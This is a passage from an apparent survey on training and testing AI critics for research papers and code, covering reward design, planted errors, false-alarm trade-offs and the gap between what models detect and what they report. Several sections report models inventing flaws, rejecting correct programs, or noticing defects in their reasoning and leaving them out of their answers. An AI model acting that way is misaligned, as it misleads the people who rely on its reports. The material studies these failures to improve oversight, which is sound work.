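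Fang and colleagues also tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. They retrained the earlier critics on the same model and data as their own. The other three systems prompt a much larger model. The table shows the errors each system found and how well it predicted human scores on a separate set of 1,000 papers, using the formula above.

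| System | Model | Score prediction | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, retrained | 8B | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview, retrained | 8B | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL, rebuilt | 8B | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 8B | 0.88 | 27% |
| AgentReview | 397B | 0.78 | 15% |
| TreeReview | 397B | 0.80 | 19% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 397B | 0.83 | 21% |

The two critics trained only by imitation predicted scores slightly better than the large prompted models but found almost none of the errors. A critic can evidently learn to predict how much reviewers will like a paper without learning to find its mistakes. The rebuilt ReviewRL had the same rewards as ProReviewer, so ProReviewer's lead over it probably comes from the log and the step-by-step reading. ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 is only about seven papers and could be chance. ProReviewer also missed almost three quarters of the errors,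 including some it had recorded in its log but left out of the review.

Agreement with reviewers is probably a weak substitute for finding flaws. If four reviewers worked independently and each had a 27% chance of finding a given flaw, the rate for unassisted labelers in the study by Saunders and colleagues, all four would still miss it 28% of the time. A critic scored on agreement with their reviews would then get no credit for finding it. Averaging scores also hides disagreement. A paper with scores of 3 and 8 has the same average as one that both reviewers rated 5.5, even if the low score came from the only reviewer who noticed a serious error.

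### ActReview and the use of rebuttals

Rebuttals show how authors responded to each criticism. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, used them to train a critic that gives more specific advice. They collected reviews and rebuttals for 15,819 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP and turned them into about 40,000 training examples:

1. GPT-5.4 splits each review into single criticisms, which the researchers sort into 17 categories, such as an unclear method or missing comparisons.
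2. GPT-5.4 matches each criticism with the part of the rebuttal that answers it. In a human check of 50 papers, 95% of the matches were right.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrites the criticism as a claim about what is wrong and suggestions that say what to change, where, how and to what end. It uses the rebuttal to find a workable solution but may not mention it.
4. A program selects the passages of the paper that the critic will read during training, two for a claim and five for suggestions.

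In one example, a reviewer objected that a paper did not justify combining two additions to its training loss. In their rebuttal, the authors explained what each addition did and pointed to further experiments. The rewritten critique recommends testing each addition alone and both together. People checked 500 rewritten examples and accepted 85%. The most common fault was a suggestion without clear support in the rebuttal.

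Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 90% of the examples and used the rest for GRPO. For each remaining example, they gave GPT-5.4 several outputs of the fine-tuned critic and two reference answers, and had it write a rubric for that particular criticism. Including the critic's outputs allowed GPT-5.4 to write requirements that target the critic's actual mistakes.

A rubric contains hard constraints, such as not inventing the paper's content, and weighted requirements. If requirement k has weight w_k and receives a grade g_k from 1 to 5, the reward is

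R = Σₖ w_k (g_k − 1) / 4

with weights that sum to 1. Breaking a hard constraint reduces the reward to 0. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and grades of 5, 3 and 1, the reward is 0.65.

One paper in the data, on point clouds (sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes), judged its results on artificial data only by eye. The rubric for this paper calls for an experiment that varies properties such as curvature, a specific way to measure the error, and a place in the paper for the results, whereas a general rubric would reward almost any request for more experiments.

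Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. GPT-5.4 scored the results.

| Training | Claims, overall | Suggestions, actionability | Suggestions, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, one rubric for all papers | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, judge's scores without a rubric | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, a rubric for each criticism | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

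The specific rubrics did best on every measure. The shared rubric was no better than supervised fine-tuning, which is surprising because the judge without a rubric also applied the same general criteria to every paper. The gap between the shared rubric and the judge without one suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt or on chance. The comparison may also favor the rubric-based reward, because GPT-5.4 also wrote the training data and rubrics and graded the critic during training.

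### Whether ActReview's criticisms were true

Ma and colleagues had people check whether the criticisms were valid, which most of the other projects did not do. Reviewers who had not seen the original reviews or rebuttals found 175 weaknesses in 50 recent papers. For each weakness, every model received the paper and the weakness's category, then wrote a claim and suggestions. Two annotators rated these from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written them.

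| Measure | GPT-5.1, structured prompt | ActReview after SFT | ActReview after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| The comment is technically correct | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| The suggestion would solve the problem | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.70 |
| Comments with an unsupported weakness | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Comments that present an optional fix as necessary | 5.7% | 19.4% | 17.1% |

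Training made the suggestions much more useful but barely changed how often the criticisms were true. Unsupported weaknesses fell from 4.0% to 2.9%, a difference of two comments. The critic also became more dogmatic than GPT-5.1, perhaps because each training example presents the authors' solution as the thing to do.

This test makes finding flaws easier than in practice, because the critic is told where to look. To review a whole paper, it has to go through all 17 categories and stay silent when one doesn't apply. In a separate test on 360 cases without a supported weakness, it stayed silent 78.3% of the time. At that rate, it would raise about 2.6 unfounded criticisms of a paper to which 12 categories don't apply. Its training data contained no examples in which the right response was to stay silent.

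Rebuttal data also overrepresents flaws that authors can repair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark excludes disputes about novelty, as well as flaws that no revision could fix, which are often the most important ones. Authors may also agree to an unnecessary experiment to please a reviewer, so a promised change doesn't prove that the criticism was right. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RbtAct and GoodPoint, which also learn from authors' responses. GoodPoint counts feedback as constructive only if it is valid and actionable.

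### Other sources of truth about research errors

Rewarding a critic for finding real flaws requires papers whose errors are known independently of the reviewers. Planted errors are the easiest to produce in large numbers. Fang and colleagues used them only for testing, but a developer could train a critic on both the altered and original versions of a paper. The critic would gain reward for reporting the planted error in the altered version and lose reward for making the same complaint about the original. As with CriticGPT's planted bugs, these errors might differ from the ones researchers make naturally.

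Corrected papers contain natural errors, and comparing the original and corrected versions shows where they were. As with the bug fixes that Feng and colleagues used, if a critic reported a real error that nobody had corrected yet, the report would count as a false alarm. Retraction notices can identify more serious errors, but some concern fabricated data that a reader could not detect from the text, and training on those would teach a critic to guess. A critic may also remember from its original training that a well-known paper was retracted.

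Rerunning a paper's code can show whether it produces the reported numbers. Bai and colleagues similarly trained critics to predict the measured effects of changes to machine learning programs. Software versions and random variation also affect results, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the paper is wrong, and whoever trains the critic needs to run the code several times.

Replications test a paper's claim on new data, but they are slow and can fail by chance. A replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. A failed replication also provides only a verdict, and a critic can reach the same verdict for the wrong reason. Meta-verification could help where a written explanation of the error exists, such as a correction notice or the description of a planted error.

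None of these critics specializes in AI safety research. Planted errors and repeated runs should work for experimental safety papers as they do for other machine learning papers. Conceptual arguments about safety have no code to run, so ratings like those Cooper and colleagues collected for philosophical arguments are probably a better starting point.

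## Balancing complete coverage against invented flaws

A critic is rarely certain that a flaw is real, so it needs a threshold for how likely a flaw must be to be real before it goes in the critique. Suppose it finds five possible flaws, with probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of being real. If it reports only the first, the critique contains 0.8 real flaws and 0.2 invented ones on average. If it reports all five, the averages are 2.1 real flaws and 2.9 invented ones. While building CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

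*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 174 code changes, each of which had introduced a known bug. One reviewer read each change once, while another went back over its review with instructions to look for missed bugs. A judge sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant or trivial comments).

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Useful comments per noisy one |
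|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, looking for missed bugs | 32.8% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, looking for missed bugs | 27.6% | 0.91 |

These figures imply that GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs but also wrote about 160 more noisy comments, or 16 per additional bug. GPT-5-mini wrote about 34 noisy comments for each additional bug. Longer reviews don't fully explain the extra noise, because GPT-5.2 wrote fewer comments in total when it looked for missed bugs, and noisy comments replaced some of its sound suggestions.

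Longer lists also bring diminishing returns. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 1,000 code changes with bugs that people later confirmed. When asked for a more comprehensive review, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.7 to 4.4 comments per change, and the share of human-caught bugs it found rose from 71.5% to 78.4%. Claude Opus 5 went from 5.8 to 9.3 comments, but its share rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%. The test counts only known bugs, so it can't show how many of the added comments were false.

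### When most of the work is sound

The damage from false alarms depends on how much of the work is flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed and a critic catches 80% of them, which gives 80 true alarms. If it also raises an alarm on 20% of the 900 sound answers, it adds 180 false ones. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are then right. In general, if w is the share of flawed answers, h the share of those that the critic catches and a the share of sound answers on which it raises an alarm, the share of alarms that are right is

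wh / (wh + (1 − w)a).

The table gives this share for a critic that always catches 80% of the flawed answers.

| Flawed answers | Alarm on 20% of sound answers | Alarm on 5% of sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% |

If 10% of answers are flawed, and a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones, only 31% of the answers it flags are actually flawed. Catching every flaw would raise that share only to 36%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 64%. A critic can therefore score well on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and still annoy users whose work is mostly sound.

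Some models wrongly report flaws in far more than 20% of sound work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their requirements. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from one benchmark, HumanEval.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
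| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

These are older models without special training as critics, but the pattern matters because a critic must always explain its verdict and often suggest a fix. Asking GPT-4o for both cut the share of buggy programs it approved from 2.4% to zero but nearly tripled its false alarms. If one program in ten were buggy, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 29% to 13%. The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, so the request for a fix seems to have changed the verdict before the model had written any reasons.

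Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48%, the model claimed a mistake in the program's logic, often without giving an example that could prove the claim wrong. Another 14% relied on an unstated requirement, 13% on a nonexistent boundary error (such as "less than" in place of "at most"), and 12% on a misreading of the task.

### CriticGPT with and without people

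One of CriticGPT's published critiques identifies a real flaw but also makes a needless complaint. The program under review should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, but it just checks that the path starts with those characters, so a file in `/safedir2` would pass. CriticGPT caught this, but it also objected that the program opens files only for reading, when the user had not asked for anything else.

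Human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the models' critiques, on both planted bugs and natural errors. Prompted ChatGPT had the highest rates. CriticGPT's rates were substantially lower, though McAleese and colleagues still call them "quite high". People who worked with CriticGPT had rates between those of CriticGPT and people working alone.

Reinforcement learning alone made the critic much more precise but also more conservative. The researchers give this as one reason why, without the search, it could be less complete than ChatGPT on natural errors. The other reason is that it had received less computation.

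In the human-machine teams, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. Their critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented flaws than CriticGPT's. No setting of the model alone achieved as good a combination of completeness and few invented flaws.

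Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Deleting false claims therefore didn't make the critiques noticeably more popular, perhaps because raters don't always recognize a false claim.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, called a highlight. Force Sampling Beam Search uses this format to produce critiques of different lengths and then chooses among them:

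1. The program begins the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic samples four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending of each and adds the marker again, so the critic has to comment on another passage. It samples four continuations of each.
4. Scoring and continuing happen three times in all, which gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
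5. The program selects the critique with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of highlights

where m is a modifier that the builder chooses. Critique A in the table makes two points and has a higher reward score. Critique B makes five points.

| Critique | Reward score | Highlights | Total with m = 0.05 | Total with m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 | 1.15 | 1.9 |

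A modifier of 0.05 selects A, and one of 0.2 selects B. The choice flips at 0.1, where B's three additional highlights exactly make up for its lower score.

McAleese and colleagues used four settings, which gave between two and five highlights on average, and chose the one that gave four for the standard CriticGPT. The builder can change the setting after training, but the search requires 28 critiques for each answer. The modifier also rewards a highlight whether or not the problem exists, so only the reward model's score discourages invented flaws. The results also depend on the critic, since the same search and reward model made ChatGPT's critiques more complete but never as precise as CriticGPT's. The researchers don't know which setting would help raters produce the best training data.

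### Where builders can set the balance

Search is only one option. The table compares six others.

| Where to set the balance | How it reduces false alarms | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound work in training | Teaches the critic when to report nothing | Work in use may have a different share |
| Penalty for false claims | Raises the confidence that a claim needs | Punishes real flaws missing from the answer key |
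| Second model that checks each claim | Removes claims it can refute | Can share the critic's mistakes |
| Voting across samples | Removes claims that rarely recur | Also removes real flaws that are hard to find |
| Severity threshold | Removes minor points | Keeps false claims that sound serious |
| Person who deletes claims | Removes false and unimportant points | Takes time, and people can believe false claims |

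In *Critique to Verify* (2025), the critic always answered "wrong" when about 75% of its training samples were wrong, and an even mix of right and wrong samples fixed this. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) also trained on equal numbers of each. But a critic trained on an even mix may give probabilities that are accurate only when half of all work is flawed. If it gives an answer an 80% chance of being flawed, the odds are 4 to 1. Where only one answer in ten is flawed, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The builder then has to require stronger evidence before the critic reports a flaw.

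In *Honesty Is a Race*, a critic of short programs receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "correct", even if the program has a bug. It receives r for giving an input on which a buggy program fails, and nothing for a false claim. Claiming a bug therefore has the higher expected reward only if the critic's chance of giving a valid input exceeds 0.3/r, which is 30% if r is 1 and 60% if r is 0.5.

Feng and colleagues adjusted the balance after people had tried early versions of SWE-Check. They first optimized F1, and the critic flagged many harmless changes. They then switched to a measure that favors precision P over recall R,

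F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

with β = 0.5. A critic with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 has the same F1 (0.62) as one with the two values reversed. With β = 0.5, the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.71.

This measure describes many critiques together, so Feng and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that can score a single critique, ½P + R. The larger weight on recall follows from the original measure's formula if the critic's recall started at about a third of its precision. If a change has no known bug, reporting nothing scores the full 1.5 and reporting anything scores 0. If it has one bug, a critic that finds it and invents another still scores 1.25. When the critic has only one suspicion about a change, reporting it raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be real. That threshold falls to 33% for a second suspicion when the critic has already found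 one certain bug. Most of the pressure against invented flaws therefore comes from the changes in the training data that have no known bug.

A second model can filter out false alarms. In the example with 260 alarms, suppose it removes 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and 18 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right rises from 31% to 80%, while the share of flaws caught falls only from 80% to 72%. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best such filter was 93% to 94% accurate at sorting warnings from conventional bug-finding software. Its explanations also cut the time people needed to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. The filter can't recover a bug that the first program missed.

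A checking model also needs accurate training data. When *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) checked each proposed error before training on it, the true-negative rate rose by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points on three test sets, with the false-negative rate limited to 5%.

Bugbot, the software company Cursor's code reviewer, used voting when it launched. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's forum, quotes the company's description of the process. Bugbot read each code change eight times, with the parts of the change in a different order each time, and dropped any bug it found only once. A separate model then checked the remaining bugs.

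Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of finding a particular real bug and a 5% chance of inventing a particular false one, independently of the other readings.

| Rule | Reports the real bug | Reports the false one |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40% | 5% |
| Eight readings, found at least once | 98% | 34% |
| Eight readings, found at least twice | 89% | 6% |
| Eight readings, found at least five times | 17% | Under 0.1% |

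If a bug must be found twice to be reported, the chance of reporting the real bug more than doubles, while the chance of reporting the false one barely changes. Requiring a strict majority would lose most of the benefit.

Models can also make the same mistake, and then neither voting nor a second model helps much. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents, some assigned to refute claims, that all agreed the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

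Yang and colleagues had reviewers rank their own comments by severity. The first three comments covered 89% of the known bugs that the reviewers found, so showing only those three would have missed few of these bugs. This supports asking for a long list of comments and then keeping only the most severe.

Some improvements raise precision without lowering recall. Users of SWE-Check complained about reports that the critic could have ruled out by looking up a definition, so Feng and colleagues gave it lookup tools and retrained it.

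### Code reviewers in use

Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall in OpenAI's deployed reviewer. Users can change this balance by instructing it to report anything from only the most certain and critical problems to as many as possible. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

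Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive design, in which an average review costs $15 to $25. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a further step tries to rule out false ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and the further step checks each claim against how the code behaves. At Anthropic, the system reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored some false alarms without marking them.

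Cursor measures how many of the reported bugs developers fix before they accept a change. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao), the company says developers fixed 78% of the bugs Bugbot reported, up from 52% at launch, compared with 31% to 63% for five competing products. A language model decided whether each bug had been fixed. Bugbot also turns developers' negative reactions and replies into rules for later reviews.

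Zhao treats the unresolved comments as false positives, but developers can leave a real bug for later or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer. A comparison by one of the competitors also needs independent confirmation. Neither Cursor's measure nor Anthropic's counts bugs the reviewer missed.

Yang and colleagues found that the best model reviewer caught 71.9% of known bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. Adding the bugs that people had caught in their original reviews brought the total to 82.1%. Model reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most misses therefore happened after the reviewer had opened the right file, when it either misdiagnosed the problem or said nothing.

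### What a false alarm costs

Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of showing a finding as

pS − V − (1 − p)F

where p is the probability that it is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the additional harm of a false alarm. Showing it pays if

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

The table applies this rule to made-up costs. Each row has its own unit, such as minutes of work or percentage points of accuracy.

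| Use | S | V | F | Report if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 15 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Human rater, with an explanation that is easy to check | 15 | 2 | 10 | 48% |
| Automatic revision | 30 | 0 | 10 | 25% |
| Automatic revision, with tests that reject most bad revisions | 30 | 0 | 1 | 3% |
| Security review, serious flaw | 2,400 | 120 | 30 | 6% |

A human rater has limited time and can give a wrong rating after believing a false claim from the critic. The critic shouldn't report a finding that would take more time to check than it is worth, even if the finding is certainly correct. Many remarks about style fall into this category.

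In an automatic revision loop, nobody reads the critique, and the main risk is damage to sound work. The table reuses the rates of the stronger critic in the earlier example, whose critiques lead to revisions that fix 30% of flawed answers and damage 10% of sound ones. If tests can detect the damage and the loop can restore the earlier version, a false alarm wastes little more than computation, so the critic can report almost any possible flaw.

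Security reviewers have good reason to report even unlikely flaws, because missing a serious one can do great harm. But someone else often has to check those reports. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. If each report takes two hours to check, a 5% rate means 40 hours of work per real flaw. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) also found that false reports limit the practical value of such tools on large programs. A security critic can still search widely if it tests possible flaws first and sends maintainers only those it can demonstrate, for example with an input that triggers the flaw.

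## Testing a critic before relying on it

A critic's reward can rise during training without the critic becoming more useful. Six tests cover most of what a builder needs to know. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a critic that does badly can go back to training before people spend hours evaluating it.

| Test | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Work with planted flaws | Share of those flaws that the critic describes | How it does on natural flaws |
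| Work with natural flaws | Share of the known flaws that it describes | How many unrecorded flaws it misses |
| Sound work | How often it raises a false alarm | Whether it can find anything |
| A generator not used in training | Correction and damage rates | Whether its statements are true |
| The same compute without critiques | Whether critiques are worth their cost | Whether people would find them useful |
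| The people who will use it | Their decisions with and without the critic | Flaws that both they and the critic miss |

### Planted flaws, natural flaws and sound work

A critic tested on work with planted flaws should get credit only for describing the flaw, not for simply rejecting the work. Some of the flaws should be of kinds absent from its training data.

The share of flaws a critic catches depends on the mix of flaws in the test. Suppose a critic catches 90% of calculation errors and 20% of missing details. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 55% of the flaws. If real work has 80% missing details and 20% calculation errors, it catches only 34%. Past bug fixes and corrected papers provide natural flaws, but only ones that somebody has already found.

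A builder can measure false alarms by pairing each flawed piece of work with its sound original, which keeps the topic and difficulty the same. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses 225 pieces of medical reasoning and a corrupted counterpart of each. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations, includes 400 clean and corrupted pairs. A critic that raises no false alarms on a sample of only 100 sound pieces could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. If only 1% of the work is flawed, that rate would produce about three false alarms for every real flaw.

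Reading some of the critiques also helps. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer rejected a correct count of 17 circles by citing an irrelevant theorem, and the generator changed the answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in that study often approved answers by restating their reasoning in polished language without checking it, which a builder who reads only the rejections won't notice.

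### Other generators

Correction and damage rates depend on the generator as well as the critic. *A-ProS* (2026) paired three critics with two generators on programming contest problems. GPT-5 solved 85, 87 or 90 problems, depending on the critic, and GPT-4 solved 31, 34 or 38. Switching the generator changed the number of problems solved far more than switching the critic did. The critics ranked in the same order with both generators. *A-ProS* interprets this as a sign that the critics' abilities carry over between generators, but two random rankings of three critics would match one time in six.

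*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) isolates the generator's role by giving different models the same draft and the same complete, exact feedback. A builder can run a similar test by giving the new generator critiques that are known to be correct. If the generator can't use those either, the critic isn't the main problem.

The test should cover more than one new generator and more than one kind of task, since Caddie's advice helped larger agents on some tasks but not on others. *Steer, Don't Solve* also tested its critics on software issues in other programming languages. If the critic and generator come from the same model, the builder should compare the critic's accuracy on that model's work with its accuracy on other models' work. A model that made a false assumption while solving a problem may repeat it while checking the solution. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning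 about audio, only two models judged their own reasoning more accurately than other models' reasoning.

### The same compute without critiques

Writing an answer, a critique and a revision takes three calls to a model. If a generator has a 60% chance of solving each problem, a majority vote among three answers is right at least 64.8% of the time. A critic that raises accuracy from 60% to 64% therefore does worse than a majority vote that uses the same number of calls.

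*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with two well-known methods in which a model criticizes its own work, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Using the same number of tokens, both did worse than repeated sampling on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models had no special training as critics, so a trained critic might still be worth the tokens it uses.

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite with a supervisor model that critiques individual steps. With its critiques, the generator scored 5.0 percentage points higher than a vote among five answers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 8.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench, using a comparable number of tokens. The critique method could still cost more than voting if the supervisor costs more per token than the generator.

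*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also reports that an explicit critique stage helps revision in most settings, especially with weak models. The critique stage raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 math problems from 55.6% to 58.0%, a gain of 12 problems.

Voting doesn't work for essays because no two are the same. The baseline can instead be the best revision that a judge picks from several written without a critique.

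### The people who will use the critic

A test with users should measure their decisions, because people can like a critique that misleads them. It should also measure how long those decisions take. Some people should review each piece of work with the critic and others without it, as in the labeler experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Some of the pieces should be sound, so that the builder can count how often people accept a flaw the critic invented.

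Such tests can require hundreds of reviews. In that labeler experiment, the share of flaws people found rose from 27% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, a builder needs about 110 reviews with the critic and 110 without. For a smaller rise, from 27% to 36%, each group would need about 420.

### Flaws that a model recognizes but doesn't describe

If a critic misses a flaw, it may have failed to notice it, or it may have noticed it without putting it into words. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to tell these apart, the generator-discriminator-critique gap. They put three abilities on one scale by measuring how good the resulting answers are:

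- **Generation (G):** The model writes one answer, with no selection.
- **Discrimination (D):** The model writes two answers to the same question, scores each for whether it contains flaws, and keeps the one that seems less flawed.
- **Critique (C):** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how severe the flaws in the critiques are, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins. Unhelpful critiques count as the least severe.

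Suppose a generator answers correctly 60% of the time, and two answers are sampled independently for each question. Both are right in 36% of pairs, and exactly one is right in 48%. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 90% of the pairs with one right answer, accuracy rises to 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 79.2%. If the critiques lead a person to the right answer in 75% of them, accuracy is 72.0%. The 7.2-point gap between discrimination and critique represents what the model can detect about its answers but its critiques don't convey to a person.

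Comparing answers to the same question matters, because a model could otherwise score well just by recognizing which questions are hard.

Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at discrimination than at critique on summaries, by about the same margin at every model size. Models were also better at discrimination on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but were better at critique on addition and reading comprehension. The gap may have narrowed as models grew on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite on reading comprehension. The researchers concluded that even large models can probably detect flaws they don't describe, and they saw no clear sign of the gap closing with scale.

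Two features of the method complicate this. A critic can guess at flaws and let the person reject the bad guesses, which helps critique. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a discriminator may recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed, without knowing what is wrong with a given summary, so part of the gap for summaries may not come from hidden knowledge of flaws.

The gap between discrimination and critique can also shrink without any improvement in critiques. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) shows that the gain from choosing between two answers equals how much the answers differ in quality multiplied by how much better than chance the judge ranks them. In the example, 48% of pairs are mixed (one right answer and one wrong) and discrimination picks the right answer in 90% of them, so it gains 0.48 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.192. If the generator's accuracy rises to 95%,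 only 9.5% of pairs are mixed, and the gap falls from 7.2 to 1.4 points although neither ability has changed. Anyone comparing models of different sizes should therefore also report how often each method picks the right answer in mixed pairs.

### Newer measurements of the gap

Several studies from 2026 look in a model's internal activations for information about errors that its output doesn't state. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to detect wrong solutions to math problems. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence ranked the two correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

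Much of that apparently huge gap may come from the probe detecting which problems are hard. When the probe chose among 12 solutions to the same problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did no better than a random choice. Yuan and colleagues found that wrong solutions tended to get higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, so the probe detects something about the solution itself, but apparently not enough to choose well.

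Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also found less hidden knowledge. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their probe ranked right and wrong solutions correctly 81% of the time. A classifier that saw only simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, did so 77% to 78% of the time. No single probe was better at locating the step that ruined a solution than a rule based only on the solution's length.

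What models write provides more direct evidence. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with images, each with a planted defect such as a missing image or a contradiction. They compared the reasoning of five models with their final answers. While reasoning, the models noticed the defect in 47% of cases on average, but they mentioned it in the answer in only 28%. They left 46% of the defects they had noticed out of the answer, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. But nobody had asked these models for a critique, so they may have left out the defect because they were trying to answer the question. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models can recover from a planted mistake and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

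None of these studies repeats the original comparison with a trained critic, so it is still unclear whether the gap has closed on that scale. Models still detect some flaws that they don't describe. A builder who finds a large gap has reason to reward the critic for describing flaws. If the critic is also poor at discrimination, it probably needs a stronger base model or better tools.

### Planted errors in research papers: FLAWS

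Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a test from 623 machine learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. They planted the errors in several steps:

1. A language model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim.
3. The same model, in a fresh session, removes invalid errors and ones that seem too easy.
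4. It then searches the altered paper for the error, and the researchers discard every error it finds.
5. A program inserts the remaining errors, and the researchers keep one altered version of each paper.

Running the process separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Only 5% of GPT-5's errors remained at the end of the process, compared with 32% of Gemini's. People checked 118 of the inserted errors and judged 110 to be valid.

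The tested models read the paper as a PDF and return up to ten suspicious passages, the most important first. A returned passage counts as correct if its wording is close enough to that of an affected passage or if a judge accepts it. This automatic scoring matched human judgment in 246 of 253 cases.

| Model | Found in 3 guesses | Found in 10 guesses | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
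| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

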